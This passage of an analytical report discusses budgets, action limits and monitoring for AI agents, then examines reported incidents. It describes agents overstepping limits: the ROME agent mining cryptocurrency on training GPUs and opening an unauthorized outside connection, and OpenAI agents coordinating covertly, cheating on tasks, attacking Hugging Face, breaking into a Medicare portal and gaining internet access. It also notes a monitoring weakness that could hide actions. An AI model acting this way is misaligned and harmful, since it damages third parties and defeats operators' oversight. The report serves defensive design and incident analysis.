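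| Writer | 15,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |

The analyst needs 12,000 tokens more than its share and takes them from the pool. With fixed shares, it would have failed at 30,000. If it had worked at the same time as the researcher, the pool would have held only the 10,000-token reserve, and the analyst would have had to wait or stop 2,000 tokens short.

A faulty analyst could use up the pool, but the writer would still have its own 15,000 tokens. The total stays within 100,000 only if each agent stops at its limit.

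### What the four experiments found

Ye and Tan tested the contracts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models. In the main experiment, one agent wrote Python code and another tested it and asked for revisions. The agents attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract and once without. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and the agents received budget updates. Without a contract, they had six rounds, no token limit and no updates.

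| Measure | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Token use fell by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. The standard deviation therefore fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly 73,000 tokens to 3,200. Without a contract, a few very long runs evidently accounted for much of the token use.

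This saving must have come from the limits on rounds and calls, the budget updates, or both. No contracted run can have reached the 50,000-token budget, because even one that did would have made the variance at least three times the reported figure. Ye and Tan introduced these limits and updates together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Tokens per call fell by 80%, which suggests that the updates helped, although shorter runs also leave less text to reread.

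Of 70 problems, the agents solved 37 with a contract and 42 without. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss of quality. With a contract, the agents used about 6,500 tokens per solved problem, compared with about 58,000 without.

To test the conservation rule, Ye and Tan had three agents research 50 topics in sequence with up to 100,000 tokens between them. They report no violations, but they checked only that the budgets handed out did not exceed the parent's, which any correct program can guarantee. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. If the other two had used the remaining 60,000, the total would have been 116,000. Even if the parent had held back 15% of its budget, the total could have reached 101,000.

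AI judges' scores had 26.7 times less variance for research reports written under a contract than for those written without one. Most of this difference came from one disastrous result in the group without contracts. When Ye and Tan excluded it, the variance was only 1.4 times lower.

Another experiment used 50 logic puzzles. The agent solved 70% with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, 76% with a little reasoning and 60 seconds, and 86% with more reasoning and 90 seconds. Between the first and last settings, the timeout rate fell from 26% to 10%, a drop of 16 percentage points that equals the rise in success. The longer time limit may therefore explain the whole improvement.

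The last experiment used 24 crisis-communication tasks. A quality threshold and a limit on rounds reduced token use by 23% without a significant change in quality. Without a contract, one agent kept evaluating its work and never submitted it, but it completed the same task when it had one.

These results support limiting rounds to stop expensive loops. They are weaker evidence for the formal contract, because none of the experiments compared it with a simple counter. Khan (2026) made that comparison in *Token Budgets* and found that a short Python counter enforced a tight spending cap about as well as *Agent Contracts*.

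### The story of the $47,000 loop

Ye and Tan motivate their design with an incident from late 2025. Two of four research agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, and the loop ran for eleven days until the team received a bill for $47,000.

Their source is a November 2025 article on the website Tech Startups, which they credit to Teja Kusireddy. According to Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Tech Startups retold a story that first appeared on Medium and added details about what each agent did. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* identifies Kusireddy as the engineer involved. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the account to GetOnStack and warns that the story also promotes a product the company is developing to prevent such failures.

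The published weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 add up to $25,658, little more than half of the bill. None of these retellings includes an invoice or an independent witness, so the incident remains unconfirmed. A loop like this is quite possible, but the story is poor evidence of how much one is likely to cost.

Smaller overruns are better documented. Fortune (2026) interviewed a chief executive whose agent had cost him about $1,000 in one weekend. Khan collected 63 incidents from public reports about 21 open-source projects and sub-projects, and the largest reported loss was about $2,150. The collection does not cover closed commercial systems, so larger losses may have gone unreported. Because Khan searched specifically for overruns, the collection also cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

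### Counting per request or per run

Many companies put a monthly spending cap on an account or a team. In describing its TokenOps system, Microsoft points out that such a cap acts only after somebody has tallied the spending, and by then the expensive run has finished. Some companies also use a gateway, a program between the agents and the model providers that checks each request. It acts sooner, but it usually tracks usage by account or team and cannot identify 300 requests as part of the same run.

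TokenOps gives each run an identifier and attaches it to every call, including those by sub-agents. Before each call, it compares the run's spending with its budget. At about 80% of the budget, it can switch the agent to a cheaper model or tell it to answer with the information it has. If the next call's maximum cost would exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the limit on the reply's length or halts the run. After a halt, it refuses further calls until an operator resumes the run.

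An early version had a bug that every test missed. A research agent and a summarizing agent ran as separate processes, each with its own counter, so a $2 limit on the run allowed $4. The developers fixed this by having both agents use a shared ledger, so that the limit applied to their combined spending.

In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents without controls to 1.4 cents, and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. A run can stay within the cap and still give a wrong answer, and Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps cannot determine whether the money was well spent.

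Amazon Web Services (AWS) also recommends checking budgets before each call. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* advises operators to enforce limits outside the agent's control and to set them for each cycle of work, each task and each day. With limits of $5 per task and $100 per day, a task stuck in a loop can waste at most $5, but twenty faulty tasks can use up the whole day's budget. AWS recommends slowing agents as they approach the daily limit and cutting off individual runaway sessions, so that a busy day does not stop legitimate work.

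Limits on time and frequency are simpler because they do not require anyone to estimate the price of a call. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes agents that work on software projects, with a default limit of 20 minutes per run. A project can also limit each user to, say, five runs an hour. By default, this limit exempts anyone with permission to change the project's code, so it would not apply to an attacker using a developer's stolen account.

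### Reserving money before a call

Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one checks the budget before every call. Suppose ten agents have spent $9 of a $10 budget, and each is about to make a call that could cost up to 80 cents. If they all check the ledger at the same moment, each finds a dollar left and goes ahead, and the total can reach $17.

If k calls can be under way at once and each costs at most m, spending can exceed the budget by up to k × m. For a single agent whose monitor checks only after each call, k is 1. TokenOps' default setting carries this risk because it reads a local copy of the count before a call and updates the shared ledger just afterwards. A stricter setting checks the shared ledger every time, but this delays each call.

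A reservation deducts a call's maximum possible cost from the budget before the call starts and returns the unused part afterwards. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, distinguishes reservations from preliminary checks, which can reject a call that is too large but set nothing aside for one that fits. With reservations, the first of the ten agents would set aside 80 cents and the other nine would have to wait. If the first agent's call cost only 15 cents, 85 cents would remain and another agent could go ahead.

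Khan tested a parent agent that delegated work to several sub-agents at once. The sub-agents exceeded the budget in all 30 trials with a carelessly written Python counter, but never with a counter that only one agent could update at a time. Khan's own library, written in Rust, also prevented overspending. Its main advantage is that a program that tries to use the same budget twice will not compile, so the developer finds the mistake before any agent runs.

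Reservations tie up money because the system has to set aside enough for an expensive call each time. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. At that rate, a $10 budget would support only about 16 simultaneous 10-cent calls instead of 100. Counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, brought the estimate close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

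Even a cautious estimate can be too low for models that reason at length before answering. Providers charge for this hidden reasoning, and the usual limit on reply length may not cover it. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own limits on reasoning.

### Cheap actions that do great harm

The strongest objection to these budgets is that the amount an agent uses is a poor measure of the harm it does. tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* points out that an agent may need only 100 tokens to delete a customer's record, but can use 50,000 tokens reasoning about a question without affecting anything outside itself. If an e-mail costs one cent to write and send, a $5 budget allows 500. Cutting the budget to five cents would allow only five, but leave almost nothing for useful work.

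The timing of the checks makes this worse. A single model reply can trigger several actions, such as booking a flight, sending a confirmation and closing a support ticket. If the system checks the budget only between model calls, all three happen before the next check. Better accounting would not reverse them. *Agent libOS* describes a system that can keep a reservation open when its accounting fails, but acknowledges that this cannot undo an external effect.

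tianpan.co proposes a separate budget for actions, with four classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Free | Reasoning, or reading data in a sandbox |
| Cheap | Changing the agent's own data in a way it can undo |
| Expensive | Moving money, or sending a message to a customer |
| One-way | Deleting a record that has no copy, or dispatching a courier |

The budget would limit how many irreversible actions the agent could take in a session. An agent could still run a harmless search after using 99% of its tokens, but could not send an e-mail to an outsider after using 80%.

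### Testing a limit on irreversible actions

A hypothetical customer-service agent has a token budget of $5 a day, and each e-mail costs one cent, so the budget alone would allow 500 e-mails a day. The new limit allows five one-way actions a day, and every e-mail to an outsider counts as one, so the agent could send outsiders at most five.

| What the agent does | Token budget alone | With the action limit |
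|---|---|---|
| Researches a problem and answers one customer | Allowed | Allowed |
| Repeatedly e-mails the same customer | Stops after 500 e-mails | Stops after 5 e-mails |
| Sends one e-mail to 10,000 people | Allowed | Allowed |
| E-mails one customer's data to a stranger | Allowed | Allowed |
| Runs a script that sends e-mails by itself | No effective limit | No effective limit unless the system counts the script's e-mails |

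The action limit works well against the loop. Counting recipients instead of messages would also stop the mass e-mail. But no count will stop the agent from sending one customer's data to a stranger, because that takes only one message. Preventing it requires a ban, a filter or a person's approval.

The script is a problem for both budgets because it can send thousands of e-mails with one command. To count the e-mails, the operator has to route every outgoing message through a system the agent does not control. GitHub similarly gives its agents read-only access and has a separate system carry out all changes.

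That system already limits the number of some actions, whatever they cost. By default, an agent's run can assign work to another agent only once and start only one other workflow. If every workflow could start three more, one workflow could lead to 243 new ones in the fifth generation. With a limit of one, the number running does not multiply, although the chain could still continue indefinitely. GitHub therefore also offers a setting that stops workflows after a chosen time, and a project can require a person to approve each new workflow.

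Sorting actions into classes is harder than counting them. tianpan.co classes a message to a customer as "expensive" but an e-mail that somebody has read as "one-way". The system has to classify an e-mail before anyone can read it, so it should treat every external message as one-way. Deleting a file may be reversible on one computer and permanent on another, depending on whether a backup exists.

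The proposed rule about the last 20% of the token budget is a mistake because it would stop an agent from reporting the results of a long, legitimate task but wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from sending a harmful message at the start. The system should check the number of one-way actions separately, before each one, however many tokens remain.

Reversible actions need a limit too, because undoing 10,000 small changes can take days. If the operator allows Nᵢ actions in class i, and each can do at most hᵢ of harm, the total is bounded by

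harm ≤ N₁h₁ + N₂h₂ + …

If the worst e-mail could do $1,000 of damage, a limit of five e-mails caps their total damage at $5,000, compared with $500,000 under the token budget alone. But a customer-service agent that answers 200 people a day needs a limit of at least 200, which raises the cap to $200,000. The operator of such an agent could let routine replies go out automatically and require approval for those with attachments or new recipients, so that far fewer risky messages go out unreviewed. tianpan.co describes the four classes as working in production but gives no figures on how much harm they prevent or how often they block legitimate work.

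## ROME: granted computing power put to another use

A budget limits how much computing power an agent uses, but not what the agent does with it. In December 2025 a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an AI agent had mined cryptocurrency, without being asked to, on graphics processors (GPUs) that the team had set aside for training. Mining means running huge numbers of calculations in the hope of earning newly issued digital money.

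The account takes up about a page of a long technical report, *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the team revised the report in January, but it drew wide attention only in March, when the head of another AI company posted the passage online.

### What the team was training

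ROME is a 30-billion-parameter language model built to write and repair software by running commands. Part of its training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the steps from successful attempts. Each attempt, or episode, ran in a separate sandbox under a system called ROCK, which can manage tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

ROCK can restrict each sandbox's network access and report its use of each resource, so the team had tools that might have revealed the mining early. Wang and colleagues don't say which network rules were in force at the time or what the usage reports showed.

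### How the team found out

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured rule for outgoing traffic or an outside intruder.

The violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The model's logs recorded the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

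Wang and colleagues single out two of the agent's actions. It opened an unauthorized connection to an outside address, which can give an outsider access despite filters on incoming traffic. It also used GPUs for mining, which took computing power away from training and raised the team's costs. Neither action was requested or needed for the tasks.

The match in time is weaker evidence than it seems, because if hundreds of episodes are running at any moment, every alert will coincide with some of them. The match would be convincing if the same few episodes accounted for all the alerts, but the report does not give the numbers. A network log for each sandbox would have identified the source directly.

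### What is missing from the account

Wang and colleagues do not say how many GPUs the agent used, for how long, or in how many episodes, or whether it earned anything. They published none of the logs, and they do not explain how code in a sandbox could reach GPUs meant for training.

The agent may not have been ROME. The team attributes the incident to reinforcement learning but describes it in the part of the report about assembling training data, which included recorded attempts by several other models. One of those models may have done the mining while producing examples for ROME to learn from.

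An outside cause is also possible. Heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* states that the researchers ruled out prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). The researchers' report claims only that the task prompts did not request mining or the connection. A malicious instruction in a file, or a software package with a hidden mining program, could have caused the same alerts at the same times. If the agent installed such a package, the logs would still show the agent starting the step that led to the traffic. The team could probably have told the difference from the full logs, but outsiders cannot.

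After the press coverage, an account called FutureLab2025 posted a different explanation on X. It said the model had been asked to investigate abnormal processor use on a server and had simulated a mining program to create a suspicious process. It also said the team's safety monitoring caught this immediately and nothing outside an isolated sandbox was affected. The account may well belong to people close to the project, since the ROLL Team, which built ROME's training software, describes itself as partly a project of Alibaba's Future Living Lab.

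This explanation is hard to reconcile with the report, in which the behaviour crossed the intended boundaries of the sandbox and the team first mistook repeated alerts for signs of an intrusion. It also does not account for the outgoing connection. The two accounts may describe different episodes, or one may be wrong. Neither The Block nor Axios, for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), got an immediate reply from Alibaba or the researchers.

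### What the team changed

The team responded mainly by changing the model's training. It collected examples of unsafe behaviour and built a system that inserts traps into the prompts, files or tools of otherwise ordinary tasks. One trap offers an agent editing code a shortcut that involves changing protected system files. The team then produced example solutions that avoid the traps and used them in later training.

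Axios mentions tighter restrictions on the model, and ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) mentions hardened sandboxes. The report describes no new cap or network rule and gives no results showing whether the new training made such incidents rarer. Training may reduce how often an agent tries to misuse its resources, but an operator still needs a way to notice these attempts.

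### Why a cap would not reveal the mining

In a made-up example, an agent may use up to eight GPUs to train a small model and test it. The table shows its use in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour:

| Program | Ordinary hour | Hour with mining |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unknown program | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Cap | 8.0 | 8.0 |

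The total rises by only half a GPU-hour and stays below the cap. Lowering the cap to seven would not stop the mining either, because the unknown program could take a little more computing time from training. The owner might notice that training had slowed down, but that can happen for many harmless reasons. A program that used only idle GPUs would not slow training at all.

The cap still limits the loss. At $2 per GPU-hour, the agent can waste at most $16 an hour, or $34,560 if nobody notices for 90 days. At the rate in the table, it would waste $6,480 in that time. Without a cap, the loss could grow much faster. In 2021, Trend Micro's *Groups Target Alibaba ECS Instances for Cryptojacking* described human intruders who installed mining programs on Alibaba Cloud machines. The cloud service offers automatic scaling, which adds computing power as demand rises, so a mining program can increase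 the capacity it is stealing.

A cap on computing power does not prevent the outgoing connection, which uses very little computing power. Small diversions also add up when an operator runs many agents. If each of 10,000 sandboxes diverts a tenth of a processor core, the operator loses 1,000 cores, although no single sandbox looks unusual.

### Metering by program and task

A meter for the whole sandbox would record only the totals in the table, while a meter for each program would also show 1.5 GPU-hours that no known program accounts for. Alibaba Cloud similarly advises customers who suspect mining to start by looking for unknown programs that use a lot of processor time for an extended period.

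A mining program can give itself a harmless name, so the meter should also record which command started each program and for which task. AgentCgroup creates a temporary group for each command, which would provide much of this record for processor and memory use. Linux control groups do not measure computation on GPUs, so the operator would have to get that data from the GPU's own software. A program that keeps running after its command or task has ended deserves particular attention, because it can no longer be contributing to that task.

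The meter, like any enforcement point, has to be outside the agent's reach. Trend Micro examined mining software, some of which disabled or uninstalled the security program on the machine, in one case before that program could raise an alert. Alibaba Cloud's firewall was less exposed to such interference because the cloud provider managed it.

### Comparison with expected use

Metering by program will not reveal the mining if the agent hides it inside its own training script, but the operator can still compare the computing power used with the work completed. If a training step normally takes 100 GPU-minutes, 40 steps should take about 4,000. If the meter shows 5,200, the operator should investigate the extra 1,200.

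Normal use is hard to define because agents' use of processors and memory is very irregular, as the AgentCgroup measurements showed, and training adds further variation. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues) describes a mixture of stages, some limited by computing speed, some by memory speed and some by ordinary processors, with sudden bursts when the system scores the results. An average for the whole cluster would hide most diversions, so each stage needs its own expected level of use.

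Wang and colleagues explain that GPU demand for running episodes peaks just after each model update, when many episodes start, and then drops until only a few slow ones remain. Heavy use during that quiet period is therefore more suspicious than the same use at the peak. However, the team's system temporarily assigns some of the idle GPUs to training at such times, so the comparison has to account for that training.

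Measuring over a longer period also makes a small, steady diversion easier to detect. Suppose the use per step has a standard deviation of 30%, and an agent diverts an extra 10% at every step. That extra use is almost impossible to detect from one step. Over 100 steps, if their variations are independent, the standard deviation of the average falls to 30% / √100, or 3%, and the extra 10% stands out. But if each step takes ten minutes, 100 steps take nearly 17 hours, during which the mining continues. The comparison also fails if the agent was already mining when the operator measured normal use.

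### Rules about destinations

Mining usually requires contact with an outside computer, often one run by a mining pool, a group of miners who share the work and the earnings. The messages are small, so a bandwidth limit like Anthropic's would not block them, but a rule limiting which computers the agent can contact can. Alibaba Cloud lets customers block a server's access to a mining pool, which gives them time to investigate.

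A list of forbidden addresses blocks only known addresses, and an agent could reach a mining pool through an intermediary. A list of permitted addresses is safer. A coding agent may need only an approved source of software packages and a few other services, so a request to any other address is worth investigating. But some legitimate tasks require searching the web, and an agent can misuse a permitted site to pass messages to others. Blocking the connection also may not stop the mining program, which could keep using the GPUs without earning anything.

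### False alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 5 out of 10,000 episodes a day involve mining, and a usage alarm catches 90% of these but also goes off in 1% of episodes without mining. Each day there will be about 100 false alarms and four or five real ones. If more than 95% of alarms are false, staff will probably start to ignore them.

Requiring a second sign, such as traffic to an unexpected address, greatly reduces false alarms. If the second alarm has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, both will go off in about one honest episode and four mining episodes a day. In practice, the errors are not fully independent, because an honest agent that downloads a large dataset from an unfamiliar site and then analyses it would set off both.

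Alibaba Cloud's *CWPP security alerts* tells customers to investigate "suspicious" activity, add it to a list of exceptions if it was a scheduled operation, and otherwise treat it as urgent. Exceptions should be narrow, because if an operator exempts all long GPU jobs when only one was legitimate, an agent can later mine cryptocurrency under the same exception.

It makes sense to stop suspicious episodes automatically during training, because a false alarm there usually does little harm. ROME's training system already discards episodes spoiled by faulty tools and starts replacements. It could discard suspicious episodes in much the same way, although staff should keep the records for investigation. But if the alarm mostly removed legitimate tasks that need a lot of computing power, the model would get less practice at them.

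### Did the agent want more resources?

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident with instrumental convergence, the idea that Mowshowitz had applied to The AI Scientist. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Wang and colleagues do not go that far in their report. They call the actions "instrumental side effects", which is ambiguous because an instrumental action is a means to a goal and a side effect is not.

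The mining also fits the theory imperfectly. The agent already had the GPUs, and mining left less computing power for training. Mining would have helped the agent only if it could spend the proceeds on its task, and the report does not mention a purchase or a plan to make one.

ROME's training method suggests a simpler explanation. An attempt earned a reward only if the result passed every test, and every step in a successful attempt received some of the credit. If an agent happened to start mining during a successful attempt, training would have made mining slightly more likely, even though it contributed nothing to the result. This would not explain why the agent mined the first time, and it does not apply if another model was responsible.

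The incident is reasonable evidence that an agent can misuse computing power in ways its developers did not foresee, though weaker evidence if a malicious package was responsible. It is weak evidence that agents generally seek resources, because it is a single case reported by the developers themselves, who did not say how many episodes involved mining and how many did not. Researchers could test whether agents generally seek resources by giving them the same tasks with and without a way to spend extra money or computing power, and comparing how often they try to acquire more.

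## OpenAI's agents in 2026 and the duties to monitor, stop and report

Alibaba's team learned about the mining from a firewall alert, but OpenAI traced its most serious incident to its own agents only after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had cut them off. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and told the Australian government in September.

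A limit on a single agent would have done little in either case, because the July attack came from a large fleet of agents and the June break-in took only a few actions. The amount of harm depended mostly on how quickly people noticed, acted and told those affected. AI laws have begun to regulate parts of that response.

### A large attack with little use per agent

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of the scale. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that from 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with large enough budgets to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

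Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, the 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Divided among the agents, these figures look much less alarming:

| What somebody could have counted | Total | Average per agent |
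|---|---|---|
| Messages and files (1,200 agents) | 70,000 | 58 |
| Stored entries, with large files split into pieces (1,200 agents) | 1.1 million | 930 |
| Events recorded by Hugging Face (700 agents) | 17,000 | 24 |

Fifty-eight messages in five days is about one every two hours, so a limit of ten messages an hour, as in the first section's example, would not have affected an agent working at that pace. But activity varied widely around the average. Some agents coordinated hundreds of others, and OpenAI attributes the main series of break-ins to a single agent in its technical report of August 2026. A limit on each agent might have slowed the busiest ones, but it would probably not have revealed that hundreds of agents were working together.

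### Which limits applied

OpenAI limited the number of reasoning tokens (the text a model writes while working through a problem) that each agent could use. The limits varied, and some were far higher than those in its commercial products, because the test was meant to measure the most the models could do.

Neither OpenAI nor METR mentions a cap on the number of agents, their messages, their network traffic or their combined computing power. Such caps may have existed without being mentioned, since METR did not investigate OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI removed some figures from METR's account to protect its intellectual property. But on 4 July, before the attack, heavy traffic from agents made a shared server unavailable, so a limit on the total load was either missing, too high or ineffective.

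The budgets also failed to limit what the agents did together. METR describes an agent that had spent hours trying to cheat on its task. When another agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget, the first agent sent it notes. The second agent continued the effort and assigned work to hundreds of other agents. Telescript's rule for copies would not have helped, because OpenAI had launched the agents separately.

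An agent that had almost used up its budget could even be more useful to the group, because it had less to lose. Some agents recruited others in this position and persuaded them to try experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks.

Smaller budgets might still have reduced the problem. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to join the exchange of messages. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI could have capped the effort spent on them, but it would then have missed the first model able to solve one.

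### What an aggregate limit would change

As the first section showed, individual limits add up, so n agents can take up to n × (b + r × T) actions between them, while a shared limit stays the same however many there are. The table compares illustrative limits over five days:

| Limit on messages | 1 agent | 1,200 agents | 20,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at once, then 10 an hour, for each agent | 1,220 | 1.46 million | 24.4 million |
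| 1,000 at once, then 100 an hour, for all together | 13,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Both | 1,220 | 13,000 | 13,000 |

An operator needs both the individual and the aggregate limit. The individual limit allows 1,200 agents to send about 20 times as many messages as they actually sent. The aggregate limit would have cut the real total by more than four fifths, but on its own it lets one faulty agent use the whole allowance while the others wait.

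This is harder to apply to the July incident because the agents were not supposed to exchange messages at all, and enforcing a ban is a matter of access control. The agents also had no official messaging service on which OpenAI could count messages. They left their messages on a server that supplied software packages, so OpenAI could only have capped total use of that server.

Such a cap would probably have worked as an alarm. In the part of the server's storage that the agents used most, METR found about 20 million entries. Only 1.2 million of these belonged to messages and files, and fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. Total use was therefore more than 20 times normal, so a cap set at three times normal would have been reached. This estimate is rough because it relies on a first inspection of a sample and counts stored entries, not requests. OpenAI would also have needed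 a measure of normal use that excluded its agents' misuse of the server, which had been going on since at least May.

A total for the whole server is also easier to measure than each agent's share, because it can be measured without identifying which agent made each request. Many agents originally used the same login for the server, which makes it difficult to tell their requests apart. OpenAI stopped giving this login to new agents in early July.

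The limit has to cover the whole fleet, not each test separately. The best place to measure traffic is a point that all of it passes through, as with a virus throttle on a router. Stopping all traffic there would interrupt thousands of agents that are behaving properly, which is acceptable in a test but expensive in a service with paying customers. A service could instead have a soft limit that alerts staff and a hard limit, set well above it, that stops the traffic.

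An aggregate limit would mainly have made a large group of agents visible, even if each used few resources, and stopped the group from growing without bound. It would not have made the agents safe, because the harm from their messages is not proportional to the number sent. One message containing a stolen password can help hundreds of agents.

### The time to detect, stop and report

The first section's stopping time ends when the agent halts. The two OpenAI incidents show that reporting needs its own clock, because a victim may have to change passwords or repair a system after the agent has stopped:

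| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| End of the access | Hugging Face cut it off on 13 July | No account mentions anyone stopping the agent |
| OpenAI recognizes its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time to discovery | 9 days | Up to 55 days |
| Time from discovery to notice | Less than a day | At least 29 days |

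Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about its agents' activity inside its own systems. Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, told Hugging Face, and learned that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. It shut down most of the research model's family by 23 July and the last known version on 29 July.

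OpenAI's shutdown came six days after the attack ended. Hugging Face's defence may not have been the only thing that ended it. METR found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators it identified, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. It suspects an outside process killed them but could not establish why.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the test. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, replaced it and paused some tests. It resumed them on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*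 (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack, so the delay was mainly in deciding what to do. A hard aggregate limit could have helped by keeping the test stopped while people were undecided, until somebody had a good reason to restart it.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare incident involved far less activity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents released by the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into the Medicare portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). It read parts of internal files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that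 the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

A request cap low enough to prevent this would also have prevented ordinary research. As with the single transfer order in the Quicken demonstration, the harm came from the kind of action rather than the number of actions. The agent needed stricter permissions, or someone monitoring its actions.

OpenAI found the incident by searching the records of billions of earlier runs. Logs are therefore useful even if nobody reads them at the time, but searching them is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. By October, the company had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents.

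OpenAI took at least another 29 days to notify Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail. An earlier report might have been wrong and caused needless work, but it could have allowed the portal's operator to close the weakness while OpenAI was still investigating.

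A report also has to reach the right person. OpenAI e-mailed a public address for security tips, and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, started assessing the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the e-mail. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, Anthony Albanese criticizes the delay and the way OpenAI notified the government.

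### OpenAI's new monitoring and pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. Its technical report sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

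This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. If everyone meets the targets, stopping would take roughly an hour plus the time for shutdown. METR found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board. A pause after about an hour would have come before most of that activity and long before the attack.

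The estimate covers only what happens after the monitor detects something. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it reached this conclusion after studying the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

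In August OpenAI was also developing tools to halt every agent of a given type or in a given test, and to end a test automatically if staff did not answer an alert. Ending tests automatically matters most at night and at weekends, and the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday.

OpenAI paused work in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes this as the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI announced the pause within hours of disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents, in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions.

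During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found. On 1 October it resumed training its most advanced models, now without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline environments and the tests. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This finding does not rule out a more difficult route that a persistent agent could find.

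OpenAI also promised faster reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry the company would notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025.

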